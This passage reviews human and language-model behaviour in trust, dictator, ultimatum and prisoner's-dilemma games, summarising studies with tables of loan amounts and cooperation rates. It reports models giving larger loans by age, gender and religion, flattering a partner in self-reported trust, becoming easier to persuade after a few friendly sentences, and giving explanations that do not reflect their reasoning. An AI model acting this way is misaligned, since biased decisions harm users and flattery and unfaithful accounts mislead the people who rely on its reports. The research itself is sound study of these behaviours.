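Researchers use a mean human return of 0.372 as a benchmark for models. The figure comes from *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), a meta-analysis of 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Senders passed on half of their money on average. They sent different amounts depending on whether they faced a real person or a simulated one, and on whether the experimenter paid everyone or only people chosen by lot. The benchmark therefore averages results from rather different games.

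*The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) gives more recent figures from 7,236 people who played online in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the US. The samples were representative of each country's adults by age, gender and income. Senders passed 60 percent of their money on average. Forty percent sent exactly half, 28 percent sent everything and 5 percent sent nothing. Receivers stated a return for every possible transfer (the strategy method) and gave back 34 percent of what they had available.

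Kovacs and colleagues included the 10 units that receivers started with in "what they had available." A receiver who was sent 5 units got 15 after tripling, so they had 25 available and returned about 37 percent of that, or 9.25 units. This is 62 percent of the tripled transfer. A model that returned 37 percent of the tripled transfer alone would give back only 5.55 units, so it would match the human percentage while being much less generous than people under the same rules.

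### Trust minus generosity

Cox separated trust from generosity by subtraction. For example, if senders pass $6 on average when receivers can return money and $4 when they cannot, generosity accounts for $4 of the $6 and trust for the other $2. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) reports that both Cox and an earlier study by Dufwenberg and Gneezy found that expectations of repayment explained a relatively small fraction of the money sent.

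The subtraction compares different people, so it measures the group's average trust but not how much any one sender trusted. In *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity: A Replication*, Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce all of Cox's result. They found no clear distinction between receivers who were repaying a kindness and receivers who were simply generous.

Kovacs and colleagues had the same people play a trust game and a dictator game, which shows whether more generous people also send more in the trust game. As dictators, people gave 4.3 of 10 units on average, and 51 percent gave exactly half. This dictator game did not triple the gift, so its amounts cannot be subtracted from trust-game transfers as Cox's can, but the two can be correlated. Dictator giving explained about 12.5 percent of the variation in trust-game transfers, and the returns people expected explained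 6.6 percent. When the same analysis included both, along with attitudes to risk and personal characteristics, they explained 10.4 and 4.5 percent, and 82 percent of the variation remained unexplained.

The comparison probably understates the role of expectations. Kovacs and colleagues asked people what they expected back only for a transfer of 5 units, asked them after they had played, and did not pay them for accurate guesses. This makes the measure rough, and rough measures tend to explain less than exact ones. Even so, more than half of the transfers did not look like attempts to make money. About 29 percent of senders chose amounts that conflicted with their own expected returns, and another 27 percent sent money while expecting only to get it back.

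These transfers mostly reflect goodwill towards a stranger. Senders knew only that the receiver lived in their country, so they had little reason to trust or distrust that person. A model that sends 6 of 10 dollars to an undescribed partner would resemble the average person in this experiment, and its choice could reflect goodwill, an expectation of repayment or both. To learn how trust affects sharing, researchers have to tell the player something about the partner.

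### What people do with information about character

Delgado, Frank and Phelps (2005), in *Perceptions of Moral Character Modulate the Neural Systems of Reward during the Trust Game*, gave people vivid descriptions of three fictional partners, whose lives suggested a good, a neutral or a suspect moral character. The participants then played repeated trust games with them while a scanner recorded their brain activity. All three partners repaid trust at the same rate, but participants kept trusting the "good" partner more often.

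Someone who learned only from play would have come to treat the three partners alike. The brain scans suggest that people learned less from the partners they had read good or bad things about. Activity in the caudate nucleus, a region involved in learning from rewards, differed clearly between repayment and betrayal only for the neutral partner. This fits the belief route, with people keeping their earlier beliefs despite the evidence. However, people may also have enjoyed helping the good partner, and a trust game alone cannot rule that out.

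Faces have a similar effect. In *Friend or Foe* (2008), van 't Wout and Sanfey had participants play a trust game with 79 hypothetical partners, whose photographs other people had rated for trustworthiness. Participants invested more in partners with higher ratings, although the ratings were unrelated to what the partners returned. The most natural explanation is again the belief route. But the participants followed a bad rule, and a model that consistently sends less to partners with certain names or faces could be just as predictable and unfair.

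Dictator games provide the better evidence for the preference route. Eckel and Grossman (1996), in *Altruism in Anonymous Dictator Games*, changed the recipient from an anonymous student to the American Red Cross, a charity that most people consider deserving. Nobody, including the experimenter, could tell who gave which gift. The average gift rose from about a tenth of the money to about three tenths. The dictators could not expect repayment or a better reputation, so they must have valued giving to the Red Cross more.

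Still, the Red Cross differs from a student in more than trustworthiness, because it helps people in need and a donor may give for their sake. The result shows that how much people give can depend on who receives the money, which a fixed dislike of inequality between two players does not predict. It does not show that people give less to someone they believe is dishonest. A closer test would keep the recipient's needs the same and change only a report about their honesty, again with no chance of repayment.

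People's trust in a partner depends on records of the partner's behaviour as well as on descriptions. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review, cites evidence that senders in trust games trust receivers more when those receivers have cooperated with others. The senders may be rewarding that cooperation, which is indirect reciprocity, or they may only expect the receivers to cooperate again. A trust game does not show which.

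Records can also change the behaviour of the person who has to repay. *The Influence of Trust Score on Cooperative Behavior* (2019) reports a small experiment with repeated trust games. When players knew nothing about each other, receivers returned nothing 36.8 percent of the time. This fell to about 8 percent when they saw either their partner's identity or a trust score, and to 4.5 percent when they saw both. Receivers returned more to partners with higher scores only when they saw both the score and the identity. Much of the improvement may therefore have been a strategic response to knowing that the game kept track of people, rather than a reward for trustworthy partners.

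### The name of the game

*The Name of the Game* (2004), by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, gives a fuller version of Fehr and Schmidt's example of the "Community Game" and the "Wall Street Game". American students played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma under one of these names. The payoffs were the same under both names. Beforehand, people who knew the students had picked those they thought most likely to cooperate and those most likely to defect. About two thirds cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one third in the Wall Street Game. The students picked as cooperators were no more likely to cooperate than those picked as defectors. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors' predictions, gave similar results.

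The experiment shows that acquaintances were poor judges of who would cooperate and greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. It does not show that people ignore reputation, because the reputations belonged to the players whose choices were being predicted, and those players were given no report about their partner's character.

The results fit Fehr and Schmidt's explanation that the name changes what players expect of each other. They would also fit if players inferred from the name which behaviour is appropriate, in which case they might change their choices even if they knew what their partner would do. Having players fill in a Zurich-style table under each name would help separate these explanations. If the entries stayed the same, that would mean the name changes only what players expect.

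Some sensitivity to wording is normal in people, so a model whose choices change when the game is renamed is not necessarily less consistent than a student. Comparing the size of the wording effect with that of the trustworthiness effect in the same game is more informative.

### When ChatGPT decides for the partner

People also behave differently when a machine makes choices for a human partner. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) tested this in a large, preregistered online experiment with several two-player games. When participants knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other person, their fairness, trust, trustworthiness, cooperation and coordination all declined. The choices still affected a person, so participants could not justify giving less by saying that a machine has no use for money.

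The fall in trust could come from the belief route, if people expected ChatGPT to repay less than a person would. The fall in trustworthiness needs a different explanation, because the receiver in a single trust game moves last, knows how much was sent, and has no further move by the sender to predict. One possible explanation, from Rabin's theory, is that the receiver has less kindness to repay when ChatGPT chose the transfer, because the person on the other side did them no deliberate favour.

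Dvorak and colleagues found no decline in generosity when participants were unsure whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. Neither explanation easily accounts for this. If participants expected less from ChatGPT or felt they owed it less, even a moderate chance of facing it should have made them somewhat less generous. Participants also had difficulty telling ChatGPT's decisions from human ones, and often let ChatGPT decide for them, especially when the other player would not be told.

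## Experiments in which the partner is described or labelled to the model

Language models change their decisions a great deal when researchers describe a partner differently. They recommend larger loans for borrowers they rate as honest, as a careful lender would. But some increase the loan at least as much for a borrower's age as for honesty, and labels such as "a person" or "another AI" shift different models' decisions in opposite directions. In most of these experiments, the partner's conduct also affects the outcome, so a model that gives a distrusted partner less may be cautious rather than unfair.

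### Competent, kind and honest borrowers

Lerman and Dover ran the largest of these experiments. They wrote descriptions of imaginary people whose competence, benevolence and integrity were each either high or low. They also varied gender, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), which gave 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 144 different people in each of five scenarios. Five models responded to every description 12 times, for a total of 43,200 simulations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, and two from Google's Gemini series, whose versions varied by scenario. About 1,000 people, some 200 per scenario, each responded to one of 36 selected descriptions.

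Each simulation was a conversation with three steps. In the loan scenario, a user described a friend who wanted to start a business and asked about the friend's chances of success. The user then asked for a loan amount as a single number. Finally, the model answered 17 questions about the friend, such as whether they could be relied on to keep their word. Lerman and Dover averaged the answers into ratings from 1 to 5 for competence, benevolence and integrity.

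The models' ratings followed the descriptions closely. In the senior-manager scenario, their average ratings of high and low competence differed by 3.58 points out of a possible 4. The gaps for benevolence and integrity were 3.29 and 3.22. People's gaps were less than half as large, between 1.28 and 1.57.

People also tended to form one general impression of the manager. Their ratings of competence and benevolence had a correlation of 0.39, while the models' correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.11. The models could therefore rate a manager low on competence without also rating the manager low on benevolence, which is some evidence that they do more than react to bad descriptions in general. They separated benevolence from integrity less well, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.72 in the loan scenario, compared with 0.87 for people.

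Lerman and Dover used a regression to estimate how each factor affected the loans with the others held constant. The trait rows below show how many dollars each extra rating point added to the loan. The demographic rows compare men with women, 60-year-olds with 20-year-olds, and Muslim and Jewish borrowers with Christian ones. Effects in parentheses are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Effect on the loan, in dollars | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
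|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, per point | 16,524 | 5,923 | 17,573 | 7,167 | 10,831 | 4,148 |
| Benevolence, per point | −1,905 | −527 | −5,577 | (484) | (−1,305) | −7,508 |
| Integrity, per point | 9,902 | 4,823 | 10,335 | 11,489 | 13,950 | 8,910 |
| Man | 5,415 | 2,676 | 7,302 | 1,912 | 7,684 | (−4,270) |
| Aged 60 | 23,155 | 16,626 | 34,683 | 10,788 | 14,517 | (−4,174) |
| Muslim | −6,156 | −4,955 | (−554) | (−275) | (925) | (3,746) |
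| Jewish | (3,017) | 1,749 | 13,860 | 2,619 | 13,094 | (4,518) |

All five models lent more to borrowers they rated as competent and honest. Three of them lent less to kinder borrowers, as people did. Levine's theory, in which players care more about altruistic partners, would predict the opposite. A more likely explanation is that the models treated kindness as a weakness in someone who has to run a business and repay a debt, which would be the belief route.

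### Donations

Donations should be closer to a dictator game, because the giver gets nothing back. In the scenario, a friend was founding a nonprofit to support people in need. GPT-5 added $72 to its donation for each point of competence, $44 for benevolence and $63 for integrity. Per point, o3-mini added $832 for competence and $713 for integrity, but nothing measurable for benevolence. Competence increased the donation in all five models, integrity in every model except GPT-4o mini, and benevolence in GPT-5 and the two Gemini models.

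None of the three traits had a detectable effect on people's donations. The regression explained almost none of the variation in donations, with an adjusted R² of 0.004 (1 would mean it explained all of it). The table compares these results with GPT-5's in all five scenarios.

| Decision | Adjusted R², GPT-5 | Adjusted R², people |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to leave a child with a babysitter | 0.838 | 0.214 |
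| Trust in a senior manager | 0.733 | 0.615 |
| Size of a loan | 0.544 | 0.040 |
| Days on a trip with a guide | 0.366 | 0.244 |
| Size of a donation | 0.145 | 0.004 |

Lerman and Dover conclude that the models behave almost like fixed functions of the description. This conclusion fits the babysitter decision much better than the donation, where even the most predictable model had an R² of 0.255. The comparison with people may also make them look more erratic than they are, because each human response came from a different person, with a different income and a different idea of a normal donation, while the 1,728 responses from each model came from the same system. Lerman and Dover note this mismatch.

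The estimated effect of integrity on people's donations was $734 per point, slightly larger than in any model. But people could name any amount, and their answers varied so much that about 200 responses were too few to distinguish this effect from chance. The value of 0.004 therefore does not mean that people would give as much to a dishonest founder as to an honest one.

The donation also differs from a gift in a dictator game because the founder receives all the money and decides how much goes to people in need and how much to other expenses. A donor who cares about those people has good reason to give less to a dishonest founder, even without wishing the founder harm. To isolate fairness, researchers would have to let the founder keep the gift for personal use, so that honesty no longer affected who benefited.

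Lerman and Dover also point out that the models made the decision and rated the person in the same session. A model that had just recommended a small loan, perhaps by chance, might give the borrower low ratings to match. The ratings would then predict the loan partly because the loan had influenced them. Collecting the ratings in a separate conversation would remove this problem, as would comparing the average loan after honest and dishonest descriptions without using the ratings.

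### Age, gender and religion

A borrower's age changed the size of some models' loans more than honesty did. GPT-5 gave borrowers an average integrity rating of 4.95 when they were described as honest and 2.72 when they were described as dishonest. It lent $9,902 more for each point, so this difference added about $22,000 to a loan, slightly less than the $23,155 it added when the borrower was 60 instead of 20. By the same calculation, honesty added about $7,900 to GPT-4o mini's loans and $19,900 to o3-mini's, while age added $16,626 and $34,683. Honesty had a larger effect than age only in the two Gemini models.

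Some of the age effect may be defensible, because a 60-year-old could have savings or business contacts that the competence rating doesn't measure. The difference between men and women, which averaged about $5,000 across the five models, is harder to justify.

Religion had inconsistent effects. GPT-5 lent Muslim borrowers $6,156 less than Christian borrowers but donated $113 more to Muslim founders, so a general belief that Muslims are less trustworthy cannot explain its choices. o3-mini added $13,860 to loans for Jewish borrowers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro added $13,094. But religion and gender made little difference to how long the models would leave a child with a babysitter. The advantage for Jewish people appeared mainly when money was involved, so it may come from stereotypes about Jews and money rather than from trust.

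Donations were also between $96 and $1,684 higher for a 60-year-old founder. In the trip scenario, Gemini 2 Flash recommended almost 18 fewer days with a 60-year-old guide, while Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended about one day more. Lerman and Dover found almost no demographic effects on trust in the senior manager.

They also report that models show stronger and more systematic demographic bias than people. There is good evidence that the models' bias is systematic, but weaker evidence that people are less biased, because about 200 responses per scenario could easily miss a large effect. In people's loans, for instance, the estimated gender effect was $4,270 in favour of women, nearly as large as the models' average preference for men.

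The regressions hold the ratings constant, so these demographic effects are differences between people whom a model rated equally competent, kind and honest. Unless the ratings missed something relevant, the labels changed the amount for some reason other than perceived trustworthiness. A model that applies the same age bonus in every conversation is consistent, but the bonus doesn't depend on how people treat others, so a young borrower could not earn it by showing that they keep their promises.

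Earlier models showed a gender bias in the trust game. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4, as sender, passed on $0.55 more than usual when told the receiver was a woman and $0.21 less when told the receiver was a man. They describe this as a bias in trust, but GPT-4 may have sent women more out of generosity.

Their version of the dictator game supports that reading. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 in the trust game and $6.30 in the dictator game, where the transfer was still tripled but the receiver could return nothing. People in Cox's experiment sent about $6.00 and $3.60. Expected repayment accounts for only about $0.60 of GPT-4's transfer, compared with $2.40 of the human one. The gap between women and men was $0.76, so a difference in expected repayment is unlikely to explain all of it. A dictator game with a male or female recipient would have shown how much it explains.

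### How much a warm or competent sender gets back

Yan and colleagues also described the sender in a trust game to GPT-4.1 and asked what fraction a receiver would give back. As in their test of 20 models, they used each answer to generate the next five exchanges.

A worked example shows how the starting evidence fades. Suppose that GPT-4.1 starts out expecting a returned fraction of *m* and gives that expectation as much weight as 25 observed dollars. In the examples shown to the model, senders pass 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 dollars, so receivers hold 75 dollars in total after tripling. If the receivers returned a fraction *s* of it, the model's new estimate is

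(25*m* + 75*s*) / 100.

On average, each cycle removes a quarter of the remaining distance between the estimate and *m*. If *m* is 0.37 and the estimate from the first exchanges is 0.9, it falls to about 0.77 after one cycle, 0.67 after two, and 0.40 after ten. Yan and colleagues used nine starting fractions, from 0.1 to 0.9, and found that the answers usually settled within 20 cycles.

They then described four senders who were high or low in warmth, which is close to benevolence, and high or low in competence. Their regression for the returned fraction *r* was

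*r* = 0.184 + 0.161*W* + 0.017*C* + 0.086*WC*,

where *W* is 1 for a warm sender and 0 for a cold one, and *C* does the same for competence. The last term applies only to a sender who is both. Adding up the terms gives the following predictions for a sender who passes 10 dollars.

| Sender | Predicted fraction returned | Amount returned out of $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither warm nor competent | 0.184 | $5.52 |
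| Competent only | 0.201 | $6.03 |
| Warm only | 0.345 | $10.35 |
| Both | 0.448 | $13.44 |

Only warm senders would make a profit. Warmth alone raises the predicted fraction much more than competence alone, as Levine's theory predicts. But competence adds 0.103 for a sender who is already warm, which the theory doesn't explain. The description of the warm and competent sender called them widely celebrated and highly respected, so the prediction may partly reflect admiration or status.

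The same formula worked fairly well when the senders were real people or roles such as a doctor, explaining 81 percent of the variation in GPT-4.1's predictions. GPT-4.1 rated Mahatma Gandhi 0.95 for warmth and 0.90 for competence, and Elon Musk 0.40 and 0.99. From those ratings, the formula gives returned fractions of about 0.43 for Gandhi and 0.30 for Musk. Because the ratings and the predictions came from the same model, the formula's fit shows that the model's judgements are consistent with each other, but not that people would treat these senders as it predicts.

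GPT-4.1 was also predicting someone else's behaviour, since it was instructed to imagine being an economist studying two groups of players and to estimate what a receiver would return. A model could accurately predict that people return little to cold senders, yet return a generous amount when playing the receiver itself.

Yan and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's expectations with its own choices only for senders without a description. GPT-4.1 played the receiver, saw one past exchange and decided how much to return. Predictions based on its own expectations had a typical error of 0.119. The error was 0.127 when the researchers used expectations from the human meta-analysis, and 0.161 when they treated every fraction as equally likely. GPT-4.1's choices therefore roughly match its expectations, although the human data predict them almost as well. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 itself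 would return less to a sender described as cold.

### A person or another AI

Labels give a model much less information than a description of character. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play the ultimatum game and varied whether the other player was labelled a person or an AI. The models either played for themselves or advised a user, with sums from $10 to $10,000 and 50 repetitions of each combination. Average offers ranged from 7.5 percent of the money for GPT-5 mini to 68 percent for the small Llama 3.2.

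The table shows how much more of the money each model offered to a person than to an AI, in percentage points. Araujo and Uhlig's regression includes a separate term for games between two people, so this difference can depend on whom the model is playing for.

| Model | Playing for itself | Advising a user |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | +20.0 | +36.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −7.5 | −39.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | +10.7 | +2.8 |
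| Llama 3.2 3B | +32.5 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −21.7 | +14.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +15.0 | +0.6 |

Most of the models offered people more than they offered AIs, but Gemma consistently offered people less on average, and the larger Llama changed which of the two it offered more when it advised a user instead of playing for itself. When that Llama played for itself against another AI, it offered nearly everything. It may have been extremely generous, or it may have misunderstood the answer format, which asked for an amount to "keep" and an amount to "distribute".

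In some models, the difference between offers to people and offers to AIs depended on the size of the sum. When DeepSeek played for itself, the regression estimates that it offered a person 50 percent of every sum, while its offer to an AI fell steadily from 54 percent of $10 to 6 percent of $10,000. Gemma's offers to an AI fell from 50 percent to 5 percent over the same range, while its offers to a person rose from 11 percent to 29 percent. Gemma therefore favoured the AI when the sum was small and the person when it was large, which is difficult to explain by any view of which one deserves more.

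A higher offer to a person may reflect a higher expected risk of refusal rather than greater trust. In their explanations, the models mostly treated refusal as the main risk and often described fairness as a way to get an offer accepted. GPT-5 mini justified offering 1 percent on the grounds that a rational responder should accept any positive amount.

Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations don't reliably show how a model reached its answer. Some were wrong, such as those recommending "tit-for-tat" in a one-round game. Fear of refusal also seems too weak to explain the largest offers, because Araujo and Uhlig assume that a person would accept 25 percent, and DeepSeek offered twice that.

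Araujo and Uhlig also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept, which is easier to interpret than the share it offers. The models did not consistently demand more from one type of proposer. On average, DeepSeek's minimum was 6.5 points higher for a human proposer than for an AI, and the small Llama's was 12.8 points higher. The larger Llama's minimum was 14.9 points lower for a human, and GPT-5 mini would accept almost anything from either.

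In the older experiment by Xie and colleagues, most models sent more to people than to AI agents in the trust game. Vicuna-33b, for example, sent $0.40 more than usual to a person and $0.84 less to an agent. The models may have expected people to repay more. They may also have seen more point in giving money to a person, who can use it.

In a related experiment, Xie and colleagues gave models a choice between a fixed sum and a 46 percent chance of a better result. In one version the outcome depended on chance, and in the other it depended on whether another player would repay their trust. GPT-4 took the risk 21 percent of the time with the gamble and 72 percent of the time with the player, compared with 29 and 54 percent for people. The odds were the same in both versions, so a model that accepted them had no reason to consider the player more reliable than the gamble. The presence of another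 player seems to have mattered in itself, perhaps because GPT-4 valued the other player's gain or liked the idea of trusting someone.

### Playing against itself

Researchers have also labelled the partner as a copy of the model itself. Long and Teplica (2025) did this in *The AI in the Mirror*, using a 20-round, two-player public goods game. Each player received 10 points per round, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 before dividing them equally, so a player got back only 0.8 points for each point contributed.

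GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Each model's prompt either described its partner as "another AI agent" or falsely gave the partner the model's own name. The prompt also contained an instruction to prioritise collective welfare, an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, or neither.

The effect of the name depended on these instructions. When both models had selfish instructions, labelling the partner with the model's own name raised contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points per round. When both had collective instructions, it lowered them by 0.4 to 2.8 points. With neutral instructions, it changed them by about half a point or less. For every model except Llama 4, gaps of two or three points appeared in the first round, before the partner had done anything, so the models were responding to the label.

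Long and Teplica are unsure why the name had this effect. They suspect that the models drew on knowledge of their own abilities, since some of the models' written reasoning mentioned that both players could reason equally well. That could explain why the selfish models contributed more. A model that expects a copy to make the same choice can expect 16 points if it contributes everything and 10 if it contributes nothing, so even a selfish model should contribute. Such a model would be relying on similarity and would not need to believe that its partner was honest or kind. But the same reasoning should also have encouraged models with collective instructions to contribute more, and they contributed less.

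Part of the effect may have come from the models' suspicion of the experimenters, who repeated the rules and the partner's name before each round. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 counted the reminders and took them as a sign that it should compete. Such remarks appeared in only a few dozen of 18,000 rounds, although other models might have reacted to the reminders without saying so.

When Long and Teplica dropped the reminders, reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasoning, most of the effects became much smaller. With both players selfish, the name had raised GPT-4o's contributions by 3.0 points but now raised them by only 0.1. It had raised Qwen3's contributions by 2.6 points but now lowered them by 0.6.

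In a third experiment, the four players in each group were actually copies of one model. Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it saw its own name, whereas seeing its name had made it contribute less in both two-player experiments. The change may be due to the larger group, to the label now being true, or to both. A general tendency to trust or distrust copies of itself would not explain both results.

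### Building rapport

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried to make GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 trust another AI, which always ran on the same model. In some runs, the partner made friendly conversation for three turns. In others, the researchers supplied either a friendly conversation they had written themselves or an instruction describing the two AIs as long-term collaborators.

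The researchers measured the resulting trust with a psychological questionnaire for close relationships, investment games similar to the trust game, and tests of whether the partner could persuade the model to change its answers. After rapport-building, GPT-4o and Gemini claimed much more faith in their partner, while DeepSeek's answers barely changed. All the trust-building methods made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments stayed the same. In the investment games, the models readily cooperated when the stakes were low and nothing had caused distrust.

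Buyl and colleagues found that the trust that models reported in the questionnaire had either little correlation or a strong negative correlation with the behavioural measures. They suspect that the models were flattering their partner. The partner itself asked the questions, including whether the model had found it "thoroughly dependable", and the model had nothing to lose by answering politely.

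The scoring may also have weakened the correlation. Buyl and colleagues measured trust as an increase over the model's answer without any rapport, so if a model already gave the most trusting answer, its score could only stay the same or fall. Some models invested heavily before any rapport, so friendly conversation had limited room to increase their investments but could still raise their questionnaire scores.

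These results don't contradict the link Lerman and Dover found between ratings and decisions, because their models rated an absent third person for a user and so had less reason to be polite. But the rapport experiment weakens any claim that a model trusts a partner if the only evidence is that it told the partner so. It also shows that a few friendly sentences, which any dishonest partner could write, can make a model easier to influence.

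### Looking for the judgement inside the model

In all these experiments, a researcher changes the text and records the decision, which doesn't show how the text affects the decision. The model might judge the partner untrustworthy and therefore give less. Or the word "cheat" might directly lower the amount it gives, and the model might produce the judgement only when asked. Asking the model for ratings can't distinguish these explanations, especially if it sees its own decision first.

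Open-weight models have public parameters, so researchers can examine their activations, the lists of numbers they produce as they process text. Descriptions of honest and dishonest partners might shift a model's activations in different directions. If that shift also predicted how much the model gave to new partners, it would be a plausible internal sign of perceived trustworthiness. Yan and colleagues suggest this kind of research as a next step, but their experiments use only the models' answers.

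Even a close match between activations and gifts would only show a correlation. To test whether the activations affect giving, researchers could shift them in the "honest" direction while leaving the description of a dictator game's recipient unchanged. If the gift rose, that would show an effect. They would also need to try shifts associated with praise or general pleasantness, since any positive change might make a model more generous. If the "honest" shift increased gifts to every recipient equally, it might represent the model's own goodwill instead of a judgement about one partner.

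Long and Teplica cite an experiment of roughly this type, Chojnacki's *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025), which changed models' behaviour in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by steering activations that represented "good faith" and "bad faith". Such an intervention is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. However, good faith can describe the player as well as the partner, so the steering may have made the models more cooperative without changing their opinion of the partner. Even a model that came to trust its partner more might have cooperated only for strategic reasons.

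*Attention Knows Whom to Trust* (He et al., 2025), which Long and Teplica also mention, uses attention patterns to assess trustworthiness in systems of several AI agents. These patterns show how heavily a model weighs different parts of its text, so they may help to detect which messages it relies on. To connect them with fairness, researchers would still have to test whether altering the patterns changes how much the model gives to a recipient who cannot repay it.

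## Experiments in which the model meets the partner repeatedly

When a model plays many rounds with the same partner, it can judge the partner's trustworthiness from how the partner has treated it. Researchers measure how often the model cooperates after the partner cooperated in the previous round, *p*(C), and how often it does so after the partner defected, *p*(D). The difference between these rates is the model's responsiveness. Cooperation is a proxy for sharing here, because a cooperator gives up some payoff and the partner gets more.

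If the partner cooperates in a fraction *q* of rounds, the model's overall cooperation rate after the first round is

*q* × *p*(C) + (1 − *q*) × *p*(D).

Suppose one model cooperates 90 percent of the time after its partner cooperates and 10 percent of the time after its partner defects, while another cooperates 50 percent of the time in either case. With a partner who cooperates half the time, both models cooperate in 50 percent of rounds, even though only the first tends to reciprocate. With a partner who cooperates 90 percent of the time, the first model would cooperate in 82 percent of rounds and the second in 50 percent. An average cooperation rate therefore depends on the partners as well as the model.

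### Four kinds of response

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured both rates for 25 models from seven developers. The models made 826,990 decisions in 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and trust games. Ten games tested cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other group dilemmas. The prompts labelled the options with neutral letters, listed all earlier moves and stated the number of rounds, usually ten.

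Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. Nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each. The fixed strategies included always defecting and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

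Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The models differed much less in games of coordination and competition, so the wide range in cooperation probably isn't because some models can't follow a game.

Affonso's main text describes four types of response. The table shows examples of each, in percent, with responsiveness in percentage points.

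| Type | Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 88.3 |
| Strict reciprocator | GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 70.7 |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 83.3 |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 74.7 |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Mini | 10.5 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
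| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | −7.9 |

Many of the other models were moderate or weak reciprocators. DeepSeek R1, for example, cooperated 50.7 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.8 percent after its partner defected. All of the 25 models except Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after the partner had cooperated. A partner could have exploited Llama 3.3 70B by defecting.

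The difference between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is small. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181, a gap too small to suggest that they differ in character. GPT-4.1's rate of 1.5 percent would make it a grudge-holder by Affonso's own cut-off of 3 percent. The rates also take only the previous round into account. To show that a model holds a grudge, researchers would have to check whether it keeps defecting after the partner has started to cooperate again.

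A model's average cooperation rate also depends on how often its partners cooperate. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, cooperated 39.8 percent of the time, and Affonso suggests that the larger Claude models cooperated more because they are more capable. But Haiku's partners had cooperated in the previous round before only 50 percent of its decisions, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.6. Haiku cooperated 68.5 percent of the time after a partner cooperated and 5.1 percent after a partner defected. If its partners had cooperated as often as Opus's did, those rates would have given an average of about 51 percent after the first round instead of 37, closing a little under half of the gap with Opus. However, Opus's partners cooperated more partly because Opus did, since tit-for-tat cooperates with players who cooperate.

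### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's small models and rose in Google's. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5 percent and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 percent, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 percent of the time, 2.5 Flash 28.5 percent and 3 Flash 56.8 percent. Affonso's figure of a 33-fold decline for OpenAI compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Defection slightly less than doubled between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, although Affonso writes that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times more often.

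Across the three Google models, from oldest to newest, the rate of cooperation after a partner cooperated rose from 12.5 to 54.0 to 83.6 percent, while the rate after a partner defected went from 6.1 to 11.1 to 0.3 percent. Gemini 3 Flash was therefore more generous than its predecessors only to partners who had cooperated. GPT-4.1 Mini returned cooperation almost as often as GPT-4o Mini (62.9 against 67.2 percent) but cooperated less often after a defection (5.6 against 18.3 percent). GPT-5 Mini rarely returned cooperation.

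Larger models fit these trends less neatly. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7 percent of the time, much less than Gemini 3 Pro's 56.2 percent. So a model can follow a fairly consistent rule that its successor does not follow.

### The last round

A model that cooperates only to be repaid should stop cooperating in the last round of a game whose length it knows. Affonso's round-by-round figures show that some models stopped cooperating then and others did not.

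| Cooperation, percent | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |

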